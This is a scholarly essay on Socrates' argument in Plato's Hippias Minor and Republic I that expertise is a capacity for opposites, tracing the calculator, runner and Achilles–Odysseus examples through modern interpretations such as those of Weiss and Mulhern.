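# Skill as a Capacity for Opposites in Plato's Hippias Minor and Republic I

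## The two passages and the terms they use

The *Hippias Minor* and the *Republic* are dialogues by the Athenian philosopher Plato (about 428 to 348 BCE), written conversations in which his teacher Socrates is the main speaker. The *Hippias Minor* is short and deals with lying and wrongdoing, while the *Republic* runs to ten books and deals mainly with justice. Each contains an argument that starts from ordinary skills, such as arithmetic or medicine, and ends in a conclusion about good people that hardly anyone would accept. Both arguments raise the question of whether being good at something determines how a person will use that ability.

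In Plato's *Hippias Minor*, Socrates concludes that the person who does wrong voluntarily, "if there be such a man, would be no other than the good man" (376b, translated by Harold North Fowler, 1926; scholars cite Plato by the page numbers of a Renaissance edition). Most people think the voluntary wrongdoer is worse, and so does Hippias, the man Socrates is talking to. He has already said that we forgive someone who does harm unwittingly, and that the laws treat deliberate wrongdoers much more severely. When Hippias says he cannot agree with the conclusion, Socrates replies that he cannot agree with himself either, though for the moment it seems to follow from the argument.

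The companion passage is at 334a in the first book of Plato's *Republic*, quoted here in Paul Shorey's 1930 translation. Socrates says that if the just man "is an expert in guarding money", then "he is an expert in stealing it", and so the just man has turned out to be "a kind of thief". Polemarchus, who is answering the questions, had just settled on keeping deposits safe as the thing justice is useful for in peacetime. Socrates thus derives theft, a plain case of injustice, from the job Polemarchus gave the just man. Polemarchus says he no longer knows what he meant.

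In his notes, Shorey states the principle behind both arguments as "The arts are faculties of opposites." He thought the reasoning was fallacious in both passages and that Plato knew it. Ravi Sharma, who published an edition of the *Hippias Minor* in 2025, disagrees about that dialogue. According to a review in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, *Plato's Hippias Minor* (2026), Sharma holds that Socrates sincerely believes the principle and reaches it without logical error.

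### The conversations and their dates

The speakers in the *Hippias Minor* are Socrates, Eudicus and Hippias of Elis, a sophist, one of the paid teachers who travelled among the Greek cities in the fifth century BCE. Hippias has just given a public lecture on Homer, and Eudicus urges Socrates to praise something in it or refute it. Socrates asks Hippias whether Achilles or Odysseus is the better man. Hippias prefers Achilles because he considers him honest and Odysseus a liar. The discussion then moves from Homer to liars in general, and then to wrongdoers in general.

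Hippias claims to excel at calculation, geometry and astronomy, and Socrates remembers him boasting that he once went to Olympia wearing only things he had made himself, including his ring, sandals and woven girdle. Sharma thinks Plato chose him because he is a master of every craft but has no worked-out idea of what sort of skill goodness would be. The reviewer thinks Plato may equally have wanted him as an interpreter of Homer, and sees no need to choose between the two explanations.

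Scholars generally place the dialogue early in Plato's career, though no one knows its actual date. Paul Woodruff, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, groups it with other short dialogues that are similar in style and philosophy, in which Socrates typically questions someone who claims wisdom until they reach an impasse. Dorothea Frede, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics* (2003), warns that we lack information about the order in which Plato wrote, and that even scholars who believe his views evolved mostly agree that the works do not line up "like pearls on a string". The early date is therefore only probable, and is based on the dialogue's similarity to the others in its group.

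Some readers have thought the *Hippias Minor* unworthy of Plato. Weiss, who defends the dialogue, says critics charge it with fallacious, sophistic arguments and an immoral conclusion. Scholars accept it as genuine mainly because of Aristotle, who studied in Plato's school for some twenty years. In his *Metaphysics* (1025a6–13), he criticises an argument from a dialogue he calls the *Hippias*. Two dialogues have that name, but Woodruff takes the reference to be plainly to the *Hippias Minor*. Aristotle does not name the author, but Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote commentaries on Aristotle around 200 CE, identifies him as Plato. Aristotle often cites Plato's dialogues by title alone, and a forgery is unlikely to have fooled a member of Plato's own school, so his citation is stronger evidence than readers' dislike of the conclusion.

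The conversation in the *Republic* takes place at Polemarchus's house on the evening of a festival. The company includes Polemarchus's aged father Cephalus and the sophist Thrasymachus of Chalcedon. Cephalus says that the best thing about money is that it spares a good man from cheating people or dying in debt. Socrates asks whether justice is simply telling the truth and giving back what one has received, and offers the counterexample of a friend who lends you weapons, goes mad, and asks for them back. Cephalus leaves to attend to his sacrifices, and his son takes over the argument. Polemarchus cites the poet Simonides, who said that it is just to render to each his due, and explains this as doing good to friends and harm to enemies. Socrates makes the remark about the thief while questioning that definition. Soon afterwards Thrasymachus interrupts and takes over as the opponent.

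Book I introduces the *Republic*, but as the translator Sabidius (2013) observes, it ends with Socrates admitting that he has not found out what justice is. In the next nine books he builds a theory on the idea that the soul has parts. Woodruff finds that Book I has much in common with the short dialogues, where Socrates treats the soul as a unity. This is one reason to read the thief passage beside the *Hippias Minor*, however far apart they were written. The 2004 Barnes & Noble edition dates the *Republic* to between the 380s and the 350s BCE.

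### Craft, power, virtue, and acting voluntarily

A craft (*technê*) is a teachable body of practical knowledge with its own subject. The Greek word covers carpentry, shoemaking, medicine, navigation, generalship and arithmetic. According to Richard Parry's *Episteme and Techne* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a craft in Plato's dialogues has a function, the thing it characteristically accomplishes, as farming produces food and medicine produces health. Its practitioner also understands that goal and can explain why he does what he does. An electrician, for example, learned her trade from someone, could teach it, and can say why the fuse goes where it does. Someone who gets dead lamps working by jiggling the plug has experience but no craft. A craft need not make a separate object. When Critias objects in the *Charmides* that calculation produces nothing comparable to a house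 or a coat, Socrates answers that it is still about something, the odd and the even.

In the *Hippias Minor* (366b–c), Socrates defines a man with power (*dunamis*) as one who "does what he wishes at the time when he wishes". He sets aside hindrances such as illness, and gives the example of Hippias, who can write Socrates' name whenever he likes. Similarly, a person who can whistle a tune on request has a power, while one who hits the tune now and then by luck does not. The definition ties power to the wish and does not require the result to be good. Someone who can spell a name correctly whenever he wishes can presumably also misspell it whenever he wishes.

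Virtue (*aretê*) is the excellence of a thing or person, and the Greek word applies far more widely than the English "virtue". In *Republic* I, Socrates talks about the virtue of horses and dogs. Similarly, the virtue of a kitchen knife would be to cut cleanly. Human virtue is what makes someone good as a human being. The short dialogues concentrate on courage, piety, temperance, wisdom and justice, and justice is the virtue at issue in both passages. The breadth of these terms causes some trouble here, because Greek, like English, uses the same adjective for a good runner and a good man, and a good runner may be a scoundrel. Woodruff explains virtue in Socrates' usage as the ability to do what is right and resist doing what is wrong, which already makes it sound like a power.

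"Voluntary" and "involuntary" translate *hekôn* and *akôn*. A person acts voluntarily when he acts willingly and knows what he is doing, and involuntarily when he acts through ignorance, inability or compulsion. A driver runs a red light voluntarily if he sees it and goes through anyway, and involuntarily if he doesn't notice it, his brakes fail, or someone is holding a gun to his head.

Hippias and Socrates use this pair of words differently. Hippias is concerned with blame, and he excuses the false things Achilles says because the army's misfortune forced him to stay at Troy. Socrates is concerned with performance, and he compares, for example, a runner who chooses to go slowly with one who can go no faster. Nobody blames the second runner for being slow, but he is still the worse runner. Sharma argues that Socrates' understanding of the distinction departs from ordinary usage, so he and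 Hippias contradict each other less directly than they seem to. The reviewer for the Bryn Mawr Classical Review would have liked more support for the idea that Socrates or Plato had a clash of usages in mind.

### Reasoning about virtue as if it were a craft

Socrates moves from claims about runners and doctors to claims about just people through the craft analogy, his practice of reasoning about virtue as if it were a craft. Tsouna (2022), in *Socrates and Critias Debate the Technê Analogy*, points out that he rarely argues for the likeness. He usually assumes it and draws conclusions about virtuous people from what is true of experts. On trial for corrupting the young, for instance, he argues that horse-trainers benefit horses while most people harm them, so he might likewise be the one man who benefits the Athenians. With Polemarchus, he asks what medicine gives and to what (drugs, food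 and drink to bodies), what cookery gives and to what (seasoning to meats), and then what justice gives and to whom. By asking the same question about justice, he already treats it as a craft before Polemarchus answers.

Comparing virtue to craft is natural for someone who suspects that virtue is a kind of knowledge. The crafts were the clearest available examples of practical knowledge. They had recognised experts on whom a layman could rely, and a real expert could explain himself under questioning, which is what Socrates wanted from people who claimed to understand courage or justice. The crafts also did obvious good, and Socrates expected virtue to do more. Barney (2021), in *Technê As a Model for Virtue in Plato*, describes craft as a small-scale, well-understood model for the general practical rationality that virtue would be.

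Scholars disagree about whether Socrates accepts the analogy between virtue and craft. One reason to doubt that he does is that crafts can be taught, and in the *Protagoras* he doubts that virtue can be. Woodruff reports that many scholars are coming to think that Socrates uses the analogy to argue against people who claim to teach virtue, without accepting it himself. On the traditional account, as Tsouna describes it, Socrates relies on the analogy in the early dialogues, and Plato gives it up later, once he comes to think that virtue depends on natural inclination, training and habit as well as on knowledge. Sharma takes Socrates to be committed to the existence of a moral craft. If Socrates accepts the analogy, the good man who does wrong on purpose and the just man who is a thief are problems for him. If he doesn't, they are problems for Hippias and Polemarchus, who granted the premises.

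The *Hippias Minor* is especially puzzling because Socrates also holds that no one does wrong voluntarily, since whoever does wrong is ignorant of something he would need to know to do right. Readers call this the Socratic paradox, and by Woodruff's account Plato's works maintain it from the *Apology* to the *Laws*. (Hannan, in *The Socratic Paradoxes and Plato's Epistemology*, uses the plural because she also counts the thesis that virtue is knowledge.) If nobody ever does injustice voluntarily, the man Socrates calls good at the end of the dialogue does not exist, and the words "if there be such a man" may be his way of admitting it.

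### Three claims about a doctor who can poison

Suppose a doctor knows which dose of a drug cures and which dose kills. Separating three claims, from weakest to strongest, helps avoid drawing overly broad conclusions about skill and purpose from this fact.

The two-way claim is that whoever can reliably bring about a result through knowledge can also reliably bring about its opposite. A doctor who can cure at will can also poison at will, and more reliably than a layman, who might misjudge the dose and fail to kill the victim. Sharma calls this the bivalence thesis. It concerns only ability, so it applies equally to a doctor who would never hurt anyone and to one who murders.

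According to the neutrality claim, a skill does not by itself determine which of two opposite results its possessor will pursue. Whether a doctor cures or poisons would depend on something besides her medical knowledge, such as her character or who is paying her. One can accept the two-way claim but reject the neutrality claim. Perhaps learning medicine properly includes coming to care about health. Or perhaps medicine has healing as its own aim, so that a doctor who poisons uses her medical training without practising medicine. Parry notes that in the *Gorgias* Plato makes concern for the welfare of its object part of what separates a craft from a mere knack.

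The independence claim, known in recent debate as orthogonality, is that any degree of skill could be combined with any aim. On this view, the most skilled doctor possible might want only dead patients, or might want something unrelated to health or death. The neutrality claim is much more modest. It allows that ordinary medical training might leave a doctor's aims open while some other kind of knowledge did not. A follower of Socrates would suggest the knowledge of good and bad. One such kind of knowledge would be enough to refute independence.

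Both passages substitute justice for medicine, and the difference between being able and being willing matters most in the case of justice. On Sharma's reading, an expert in justice would be supremely able to act unjustly but never would, because she would never want to. Socrates doesn't explicitly ask anyone to grant the independence claim in either passage. The first craft he questions Hippias about is arithmetic, and his example is the product of three and seven hundred.

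## Why the expert is also the best liar

### Hippias compares Achilles and Odysseus

The argument about lying starts from Hippias' ranking of the Greeks at Troy. He says Homer made Achilles the bravest of them, Nestor the wisest and Odysseus the wiliest. Socrates says he understood the first two descriptions but not the third, and asks whether Homer did not make Achilles wily as well. Hippias replies that Achilles is "most simple". As proof he recites lines from the ninth book of the *Iliad*, in which Odysseus has come to persuade Achilles to return to the fighting. Achilles tells him that he hates anyone who "hides one thing in his heart and says another" as much as the gates of Hades. Hippias infers that Achilles is "true and simple" and Odysseus "wily and false". Stefou notes in *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?* that Hippias leaves out one line of our text and slightly changes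 two others. Some scholars blame Hippias' memory, but Plato may have known a different text.

"Wily" translates *polytropos*, literally "of many turns". Homer applies it to Odysseus in the first line of the *Odyssey*, where it probably meant "much-travelled", but the word could also mean shifty, clever or versatile. Antisthenes, another follower of Socrates, took it as praise. He explained that wise men can put the same thought in different ways, and that Odysseus "knew how to engage with people in many ways" (preserved by the philosopher Porphyry and translated in Sententiae Antiquae's *Many Meanings for Many-Wayed*, 2017). According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, Sharma cautiously suggests that Plato is alluding to Antisthenes here.

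When Socrates asks Hippias whether he means that the wily man is false, Hippias says "Certainly". His answer replaces a word that might be a compliment with *pseudês*, "false", which Greek speakers could use of a liar but also of someone who merely says untrue things. Hippias then agrees, in reply to Socrates, that Homer thought the true man and the false man were two different people, and that he thinks so himself. Since nobody can ask Homer what he meant, Socrates proposes that Hippias answer for both of them.

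### From power to the good calculator

Socrates builds the argument at 365d–369b on five premises, and Hippias agrees to all of them.

1. Liars have power. Socrates asks whether they are "like the sick, without power to do anything", and Hippias says they have great power, especially to deceive people.
2. They have this power through intelligence. Hippias denies that simplicity or folly makes people deceivers. He agrees that liars know what they are doing and are wise in deception.
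3. Someone who is ignorant and lacks the power to utter falsehoods is not a liar.
4. A person has power if he does what he wishes when he wishes.
5. The person with the most power to speak falsely about a subject is the one who knows the subject.

Hippias readily grants the first four. Asked whether liars are intelligent, he says, "Yes, by Zeus, too much so." The fifth is less obvious, and Socrates argues for it with an example.

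Suppose someone asks Hippias what three times seven hundred is. As an expert calculator, he can give the true answer, 2,100, faster and better than anyone else. Socrates then asks who could most reliably give a false one. A person who cannot calculate might say "2,100" by accident and so, in Benjamin Jowett's translation, "stumble upon the truth, when he wanted to tell a lie". Hippias would never make this mistake, because he knows which answer to avoid. By the definition of power in the fourth premise, he can therefore lie at will and the ignorant man cannot.

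The numbers here are not Plato's, but suppose someone who wants to lie must choose between two answers, 2,100 and 2,800, and has no idea which is right. He will tell the truth by accident half the time. If he faces ten such questions in a row, he will lie successfully on all ten only about once in 1,024 tries, while someone who knows the answers will succeed every time.

The expert's advantage over the ignorant man as a liar shrinks when there are more answers to choose from. If the ignorant man picks at random from a thousand numbers, only one of which is right, he has about a 99 percent chance of giving ten answers without accidentally telling the truth. Partial knowledge can remove the expert's advantage completely. Someone who knows only that three times seven hundred is more than a thousand can answer "nine hundred" whenever he wants to lie and never tell the truth by mistake, though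 he can't give the right answer when he wants to. Avoiding the right answer can take less knowledge than giving it, so the power to speak falsely about a subject doesn't always bring the power to speak truly about it.

The expert still has more power than this man, because he can choose which falsehood to tell. A merchant who wants to overcharge by exactly a hundred coins has to know that the correct total is 2,100 before he asks for 2,200. So the claim that the expert has the *most* power to speak falsely still holds, but the claim that he alone has this power does not. Socrates will need something close to the second claim.

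Oddly, Socrates also counts an attempt at lying as successful if the answer is false, whether or not anyone believes it. Ordinarily we would call someone a good liar if he gets other people to believe falsehoods, which depends on his manner and his audience as well as on his knowledge. In Plato's *Gorgias*, the sophist Gorgias boasts that an orator can persuade a crowd about health better than a doctor can. If he is right, the best deceiver about medicine may know very little medicine. Sharma also points to the *Gorgias*, where, as the Bryn Mawr Classical Review explains, Plato explores the problems with treating deception as a general capacity for manipulating an audience. Hippias, who made his living by giving speeches, could have objected to Socrates' measure on these grounds, but he doesn't.

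### The same man is true and false

When Socrates asks, Hippias agrees that some people are false about numbers. Such a person must have the power to speak falsely, and the good calculator has the most power to speak both falsely and truly about numbers. Socrates concludes that the same man is both false and true about calculation, that the true man is "in no wise better than the false", and that the two are not the opposites Hippias took them to be.

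Hippias accepts this "at least in this field", so Socrates tries others. In geometry, if anyone is false about diagrams, it will be the good geometrician, since the bad one lacks the power. They reach the same conclusion about astronomy, which Hippias thinks he knows even better. Socrates then invites him to look through all the arts, including his own many crafts and the poems, speeches and memory techniques he is proud of, and to name one in which the true man and the false man are different people. Hippias can't, "at least, not now offhand", and Socrates tells him that he never will.

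Hippias doesn't see what follows, and Socrates suggests that he must not be using his art of memory. Socrates then explains that if Odysseus was false, he is also true, and if Achilles was true, he is also false, so the two heroes are alike.

Socrates moves too quickly from astronomers back to heroes. Some people know arithmetic, geometry and astronomy and others don't, so it makes sense to ask who has the knowledge needed to lie about them. But when Achilles complains of men who hide one thing in their hearts and say another, he is talking about people who misreport their thoughts and plans, and nearly everyone is an expert on their own. I know whether I intend to leave tomorrow, and I can tell you the truth about it or lie. The argument therefore does make Achilles and Odysseus alike, but only in an ability that almost everyone shares.

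### The step from "able to lie" to "a liar"

Socrates makes the doubtful move at 367c, where he asks, "Who, then, becomes false in respect to calculation, Hippias, other than the good man?" His reason, in Jowett's translation, is that "the good man is the able man, and he is the true man". Sarah Ruden notes in her translation of Plato that Greeks of the time ordinarily used *agathos*, "good", to mean noble, brave or skilful, and only rarely to mean morally good. So "the good man" here is just the man who is good at calculation. Socrates can rightly call him able, and the problem is that he also calls him false.

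Hippias had agreed that someone without the power to lie is not a liar. This makes the power necessary for being a liar, but not sufficient, since a person who is able to give false answers about multiplication may never give one. Charles Kahn (1996), whose diagnosis Stefou quotes, thinks that Socrates keeps repeating that a liar must have the capacity to lie until Hippias supposes that anyone with the capacity is a liar. Kahn adds that Plato is aware of the fallacy and repeatedly hints that a liar also needs the will to lie. Aristotle likewise objects that choice, not ability, makes someone a liar.

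If we grant that only the good calculator has the power to speak falsely about numbers, then every liar about numbers is a good calculator, and honest and dishonest calculators both come from the group of people who know arithmetic. It doesn't follow that every good calculator is a liar, or that the honest calculators and the dishonest ones are the same people. Even the conclusion that every liar about numbers is a good calculator requires that only the expert has this power, and Socrates has shown at most that the expert has more of it than others.

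Socrates' wording is sometimes more careful than his conclusion. About geometry and astronomy, he says that *if* anyone is false, it will be the expert, which could be true even if every expert were honest. But at the end he drops the condition and says that the same man "has been found to be false and true".

The argument does undermine Hippias' pairing of truth with simplicity and falsehood with cleverness. John Pottenger, in a 1995 commentary in *Interpretation*, thinks that Hippias has already contradicted himself at 366a, where he calls liars wise while insisting that liars and truthful men are opposites. This seems too quick, since two people can be equally wise and differ in honesty. By 367c, though, Hippias can no longer hold his view consistently. He has agreed that the man who can be relied on for the truth about numbers is the one who knows about them, since even a well-meaning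 person who can't multiply will mislead his customers, and a man with that knowledge is not simple.

### Whether the argument turns on a double meaning

Many scholars have accused Socrates of equivocation, or using a word in two senses as if it had only one, but they disagree about which words are at fault. Rosamond Kent Sprague (1962) names "power", which can be for good or for evil, and "wiliness", which can mean either a false man's shiftiness or the intellectual ability that lets him carry out his designs. R. G. Hoerber (1962) thinks Socrates confuses being able with being wise, and unscrupulous cunning with good sense. Both think Plato included the confusions on purpose. Hoerber sees them as a challenge to the reader, and Sprague believes they call attention to Plato's own ethical doctrines.

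J. J. Mulhern (1968) diagnoses the problem more precisely by dividing words that describe people into those that name a *dunamis*, an ability, and those that name a *tropos*, a person's typical way of behaving. "Can hold his drink" names an ability, for example, and "drunkard" a typical way of behaving. According to Mulhern, "false" first describes how Odysseus typically behaves. It becomes a word for what someone can do at 366b, when Socrates defines the false as those who are wise and powerful in uttering falsehoods. The conclusion is shocking only if we hear "false" in its original sense. Mulhern doesn't put all the blame on Socrates, because Hippias had already mixed the two kinds of word when he contrasted the heroes.

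In the main reply, *Ο 'Αγαθός As ΌΔυνατός in the Hippias Minor* ("the good man as the able man"), Weiss (1981) denies any equivocation. She says that "truthful" and "false" are shorthand throughout the argument for "skilled at speaking truthfully" and "skilled at lying". On this reading, the argument concludes that the man skilled at telling the truth about a subject is also skilled at lying about it, which applies the two-way claim to speech and is no longer a paradox.

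Weiss has good evidence in the text. Socrates asks Hippias whether the false are those who are wise and powerful in uttering falsehoods, and Hippias says yes. Weiss also rejects Theodor Gomperz's claim that Socrates has to force the earlier admission about power out of Hippias, since someone who equates the false man with the wily man should expect to hear that the false man is able. She also observes that Socrates says a man must have the power to lie in order to *be false*, but never says he must have it in order *to lie*. Anybody can utter a falsehood, even out of ignorance, but on Weiss's account only someone who can do it at will counts as *pseudês*.

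She also rejects Mulhern's view of *polytropos*. Although the word contains *tropos*, she takes it to name an ability to behave in certain ways. She thinks Hippias and Socrates are both talking about abilities from the start, though Hippias considers this ability bad and Socrates treats it as neutral. Gregory Vlastos (1991) also takes Socrates to use *pseudês* for someone who can speak falsely if he chooses.

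Stefou inclines towards Weiss's view but also reports the objections to it. Robin Waterfield (1987) argues that if Socrates were talking only about ability, he could conclude only that a person able to lie is better than one who is not. Waterfield takes Plato to mean something more radical, that someone who deliberately exercises a talent for deceit is better than someone who doesn't. Mary Whitlock Blundell (1992) points to the lines from Homer, which she thinks make it clear that Hippias means to call Odysseus a liar.

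Weiss is probably right about what the words mean between 366b and 368a, where Socrates defines his terms and Hippias accepts the definition. But Achilles said that he hated men who hide one thing and say another, not men who are merely able to. If "false" names an ability, Socrates' argument is sound but doesn't bear on the contrast Hippias cared about, between a hero who deceives people and one who doesn't. If "false" names a kind of character, the argument bears on that contrast but fails at 367c.

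Sharma translates the Greek phrase *ho autos* ("the same man" or "the same person") as "the same person" three times, but as "the same sort of person" when Socrates sums up at 369b. His reviewer in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review thinks this change may nudge the reader towards Sharma's interpretation, on which reliable liars and reliable truth-tellers belong to one intellectual type. That interpretation is much easier to believe than the claim that Achilles and Odysseus are equally false.

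### Achilles' two stories

Hippias complains that Socrates always fixes on the most difficult part of an argument, but he doesn't try to find the faulty step in this one. He offers to give a speech proving that Homer made Achilles a better man than Odysseus. Socrates turns instead to the lines Hippias had recited, and finds it strange that the wily Odysseus is never found speaking falsely, while Achilles is.

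The evidence comes from the *Iliad*, where Achilles declares in Book 1 that he is going home to Phthia. In Book 9, soon after telling Odysseus how much he hates deceivers, he announces that he will load his ships the next day and, given a fair voyage, reach Phthia on the third day. He never even tries to drag the ships down to the sea. Plato doesn't have Hippias reply with passages in which Odysseus does lie, particularly from the *Odyssey*. Weiss points out that Hippias could have done so, and that the question would then have made no sense.

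Hippias says that Achilles speaks falsely against his will, because the army's misfortune compels him to stay and help, while Odysseus does it "voluntarily and by design". Socrates then cites a second passage. Moments after telling Odysseus that he will sail at daybreak, Achilles tells Ajax, who has come with Odysseus, that he will not think of fighting until Hector reaches the ships of the Myrmidons, Achilles' own men. He can't intend both to sail in the morning and to be sitting by his ships when Hector arrives. Socrates refuses to believe that a pupil of the wise Cheiron could be so forgetful, and concludes that Achilles was deceiving Odysseus deliberately, and so cleverly that Odysseus didn't notice.

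Socrates' reading of Homer is not convincing. The obvious explanation is that Achilles is angry when Odysseus speaks to him and has softened a little by the time Ajax does. Someone who says he is leaving and then changes his mind hasn't lied. Sharma thinks Socrates doesn't believe the reading either, and presses it to show how implausible Hippias' own interpretation is. But Socrates also needs the reading for his argument. People often say false things through ignorance, so to show that Achilles is wily, Socrates has to show, as Weiss says, that Achilles speaks falsely on purpose.

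Hippias now defends Achilles by saying that "the goodness of his heart" led him to tell Ajax something different, whereas Odysseus speaks with design whether what he says is true or false. By the standard Hippias accepted earlier, however, this makes Achilles resemble the man who can't multiply, who has no control over whether what he says is true or false. Gomperz thought Hippias's appeal to the army's misfortune was a fair defence of Achilles. Weiss disagrees, because if circumstances prevent Achilles from keeping his word, he lacks the ability to tell the truth whenever he wishes.

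Socrates replies that Odysseus, it seems, is better than Achilles. When Hippias protests, Socrates asks whether they had not found that people who speak falsely voluntarily are better than those who do so involuntarily. Strictly, they had agreed only that the person who can give a false answer at will is better *at calculation* than someone who gives one or fails to give one by accident. Socrates leaves out "at calculation", so he seems to be ranking people rather than calculators. Hippias immediately asks how people who do wrong and cause harm on purpose could be better than those who do so unintentionally. Socrates had been talking about false speech, and Hippias brings in wrongdoing in general. To settle the matter, Socrates starts again with a question about runners.

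## Why erring on purpose seems better than erring by accident

### Hippias appeals to forgiveness and the law

Hippias asks how people who do wrong on purpose could be better than those who do so unwittingly. He points out that people forgive unwitting wrongdoers and that the laws are harsher on deliberate ones. Athenian courts, for example, punished deliberate killing with death and accidental killing with exile.

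These facts show only that deliberate wrongs deserve more blame, while Socrates' claim was about which people are better. But the two are connected, because a deliberate wrong shows what someone wants. A man who poisons his neighbour on purpose wants him dead, while a man who poisons him by mixing up two jars may only want to give him soup. If being a good person depends even partly on what one wants, Hippias has good reason to think the first man worse.

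Socrates never answers this objection directly. Weiss answers for him by separating the voluntary lie from the voluntary liar. She cites a later passage in the *Republic* (535e), where Socrates says that rulers who love truth should despise the unintentional lie as much as the intentional one, and she infers that he certainly condemns deliberate lying. He can therefore agree with Hippias about the act and still think that someone who lies at will has an ability that someone who says false things by accident lacks. Weiss suspects that Edith Hamilton and Huntington Cairns, who called the *Hippias Minor* inferior to all the other dialogues in their 1963 edition, had confused the lie with the liar. Hippias could reply that the laws he mentioned also punish liars.

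Plato's Socrates replies that he disagrees "very strongly" and thinks that people who injure others, do wrong, lie, cheat or err voluntarily are better than those who do so involuntarily. He then admits that he sometimes thinks the opposite, and that he goes astray because he is ignorant. He compares his present opinion to an attack of a disease and blames the earlier argument for bringing it on. He asks Hippias to cure his soul, but not with a long speech, which he says he couldn't follow.

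Some of this is teasing, since Socrates also says that disagreeing with a wise man is the best proof of ignorance. But he is specific about where his opinion came from, and if the argument about calculators doesn't support it, he has given no other reason for holding it.

Hippias complains to Eudicus that Socrates always causes confusion in arguments and seems to want to make trouble. Socrates answers that he does it involuntarily, since doing it voluntarily would make him wise and clever by Hippias' account. Because it is involuntary, he says, Hippias ought to forgive him. The joke works because both men's standards can apply to one person. Someone who muddles an argument by accident is easier to forgive than someone who does it on purpose, but he is also worse at arguing.

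### From running to the soul

Socrates begins again at 373c by asking who is better, those who err voluntarily or involuntarily. In the Greek text, *Ἱππίας ἐλάσσων ἢ περὶ τοῦ ψεύδους*, Hippias asked about people who do wrong or act unjustly (*adikountes*), but Socrates now asks about people who err (*hamartanontes*). The second verb also means "to miss", and Socrates soon uses it for an archer who misses the target. Missing a target wrongs nobody, so Hippias can say things about erring that he would never say about injustice.

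The first example is running. Hippias agrees that a good runner runs well and a bad one runs badly, and that running slowly is running badly. Socrates then asks whether the better runner is the man who runs slowly voluntarily or the man who does so involuntarily, and Hippias chooses the first. Weiss notes that Socrates has now described the good runner in two ways, as the man who runs well and as the man who runs slowly on purpose. The two descriptions are consistent only if "runs well" means "can run well".

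Suppose, in an example that isn't Plato's, that two men each run a lap in 90 seconds, one because he is dawdling and the other because he can go no faster. The first is the better runner because he could have finished sooner. This reasoning is valid only because both men ran at the same pace. Suppose now that the dawdler's best time is 85 seconds, and that a third man, trying his hardest, runs the lap in 80 seconds when he needed 75 to win a race. The third man runs too slowly against his will, but he is still faster than the dawdler.

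Socrates then gets Hippias to agree that running is a kind of doing, and asks whether the man who runs badly does something "bad and disgraceful" in a race. Hippias answers only that it is bad. Two questions later Socrates uses "disgraceful" (*aischron*) again, and Hippias doesn't object. The word can describe an ugly posture or a shameful crime, and Socrates will use it again when he discusses injustice.

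Hippias agrees that a wrestler who falls voluntarily is better than one who falls involuntarily. But anyone can fall on purpose, and a beginner who lies down at the start of a match isn't a better wrestler than an experienced man who loses a hard one. The example works only if the man who falls voluntarily could have thrown his opponent instead. Woodruff, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises Socrates' principle as the claim that a deliberate failure is better because it implies the knowledge to do the thing right. The beginner's fall implies no such knowledge, so Socrates has to assume separately that the wrestler has it.

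Socrates goes through the remaining examples quickly. The table sorts them by kind and adds, for each, whose wish decides the result and what "better" means.

| Passage | Examples | Whose wish decides | What "better" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 373c–374c | Performances: running slowly, falling in wrestling, striking ugly postures, singing out of tune | The performer's | Better at the activity |
| 374c–e | Parts of the body: feet that limp, eyes that see dimly, ears, nose, mouth | The person who has them | Better to have |
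| 374e–375a | Tools: rudder, bow, lyre, flutes | The user's | Better to use |
| 375a | Animals' souls: horse, dog | The rider's or owner's | Better to own |
| 375a–c | Craftsmen's souls: archer, doctor, players of the lyre and flute | The craftsman's | Better at the craft |
| 375c | Slaves' souls | The slave's | Better for the master's tasks |
| 375c–d | One's own soul | One's own | Better to have, or the soul of a better person |

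Richard Robinson (1953), whom Weiss cites, thought the two long arguments in the *Hippias Minor* are the only ones in Plato where the main step rests on a list of examples. Weiss qualifies this, because Socrates gets Hippias to accept a general rule about all the arts and sciences before turning to the slaves. But the rule doesn't mention justice, and whether justice resembles an art or science is the point in dispute.

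Hippias sees that the examples may not apply to everything. When Socrates asks whether the man who does bad things involuntarily is worse in running, he says, "Yes, in running." He accepts that the parts of himself that act badly on purpose are better, but only "in matters of that sort", and he accepts the claim about the archer's mind "in the case of archery". Socrates doesn't dispute these limits but offers another example each time, and Hippias agrees to that one too.

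### The owner who chooses

At 374c, Socrates asks Hippias whether he would choose to possess good things or bad ones, and from then on his examples are mainly about owning. He asks whether Hippias would choose feet that limp voluntarily or involuntarily, an example Aristotle later attacked. Nobody wants to limp, so in choosing the first kind Hippias is choosing feet that will limp only when he wants them to. Likewise, a helmsman with a good rudder steers badly only if he means to, but a warped one may make him steer badly when he is trying to steer well. Any owner would prefer the rudder that does what he wants.

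This is a sound reason for preferring some tools to others, but it depends on the owner being separate from the thing he owns. The helmsman has the wishes and the rudder carries them out, so a rudder can be good wherever he is going, and a smuggler and a coastguard would choose the same one. The horse is a harder case because it has a soul of its own, but Socrates asks only about the rider's wishes, and the better horse is the one that a man rides badly only when he means to.

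The example of the slaves breaks this pattern, because a slave has wishes of his own and so his ability alone doesn't make him better to own. Socrates says that we would rather own slaves whose minds "voluntarily commit errors and do mischief" than slaves who do so involuntarily, because they are better fitted for their duties. Weiss supposes that a slave's skill is to carry out his master's wishes well. But a slave who ruins dinner on purpose is acting on his own wishes and against his master's. A master might still prefer a good cook who sometimes spoils the food out of spite to a bad cook who always does his best, since he could hope to win the good cook over. But he might also worry that the good cook would put something harmful in the food.

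Socrates then asks whether we should want our own soul to be in the best possible condition, and whether it will be better if it does evil voluntarily or involuntarily. A rudder's owner is separate from the rudder and decides where to steer, but it is hard to say who is separate from his own soul in this way. If the soul includes a person's wishes, then a soul that does evil voluntarily wants to do evil, and the reason for preferring an obedient rudder doesn't apply to it. If the soul is only a set of abilities, Hippias would be right to choose the more able one, but he could have an excellent soul in this sense and still be a bad person.

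Socrates has also stopped saying what the mind is supposed to be better *for*. He called the archer's mind better for archery and the doctor's better in the art of medicine, and in the Greek he calls the slaves' minds better "for these things". But he asks only whether our own mind will be "better". Hippias at last objects that it would be terrible if people who do wrong voluntarily were better, using again the verb for injustice that Socrates had avoided throughout the examples.

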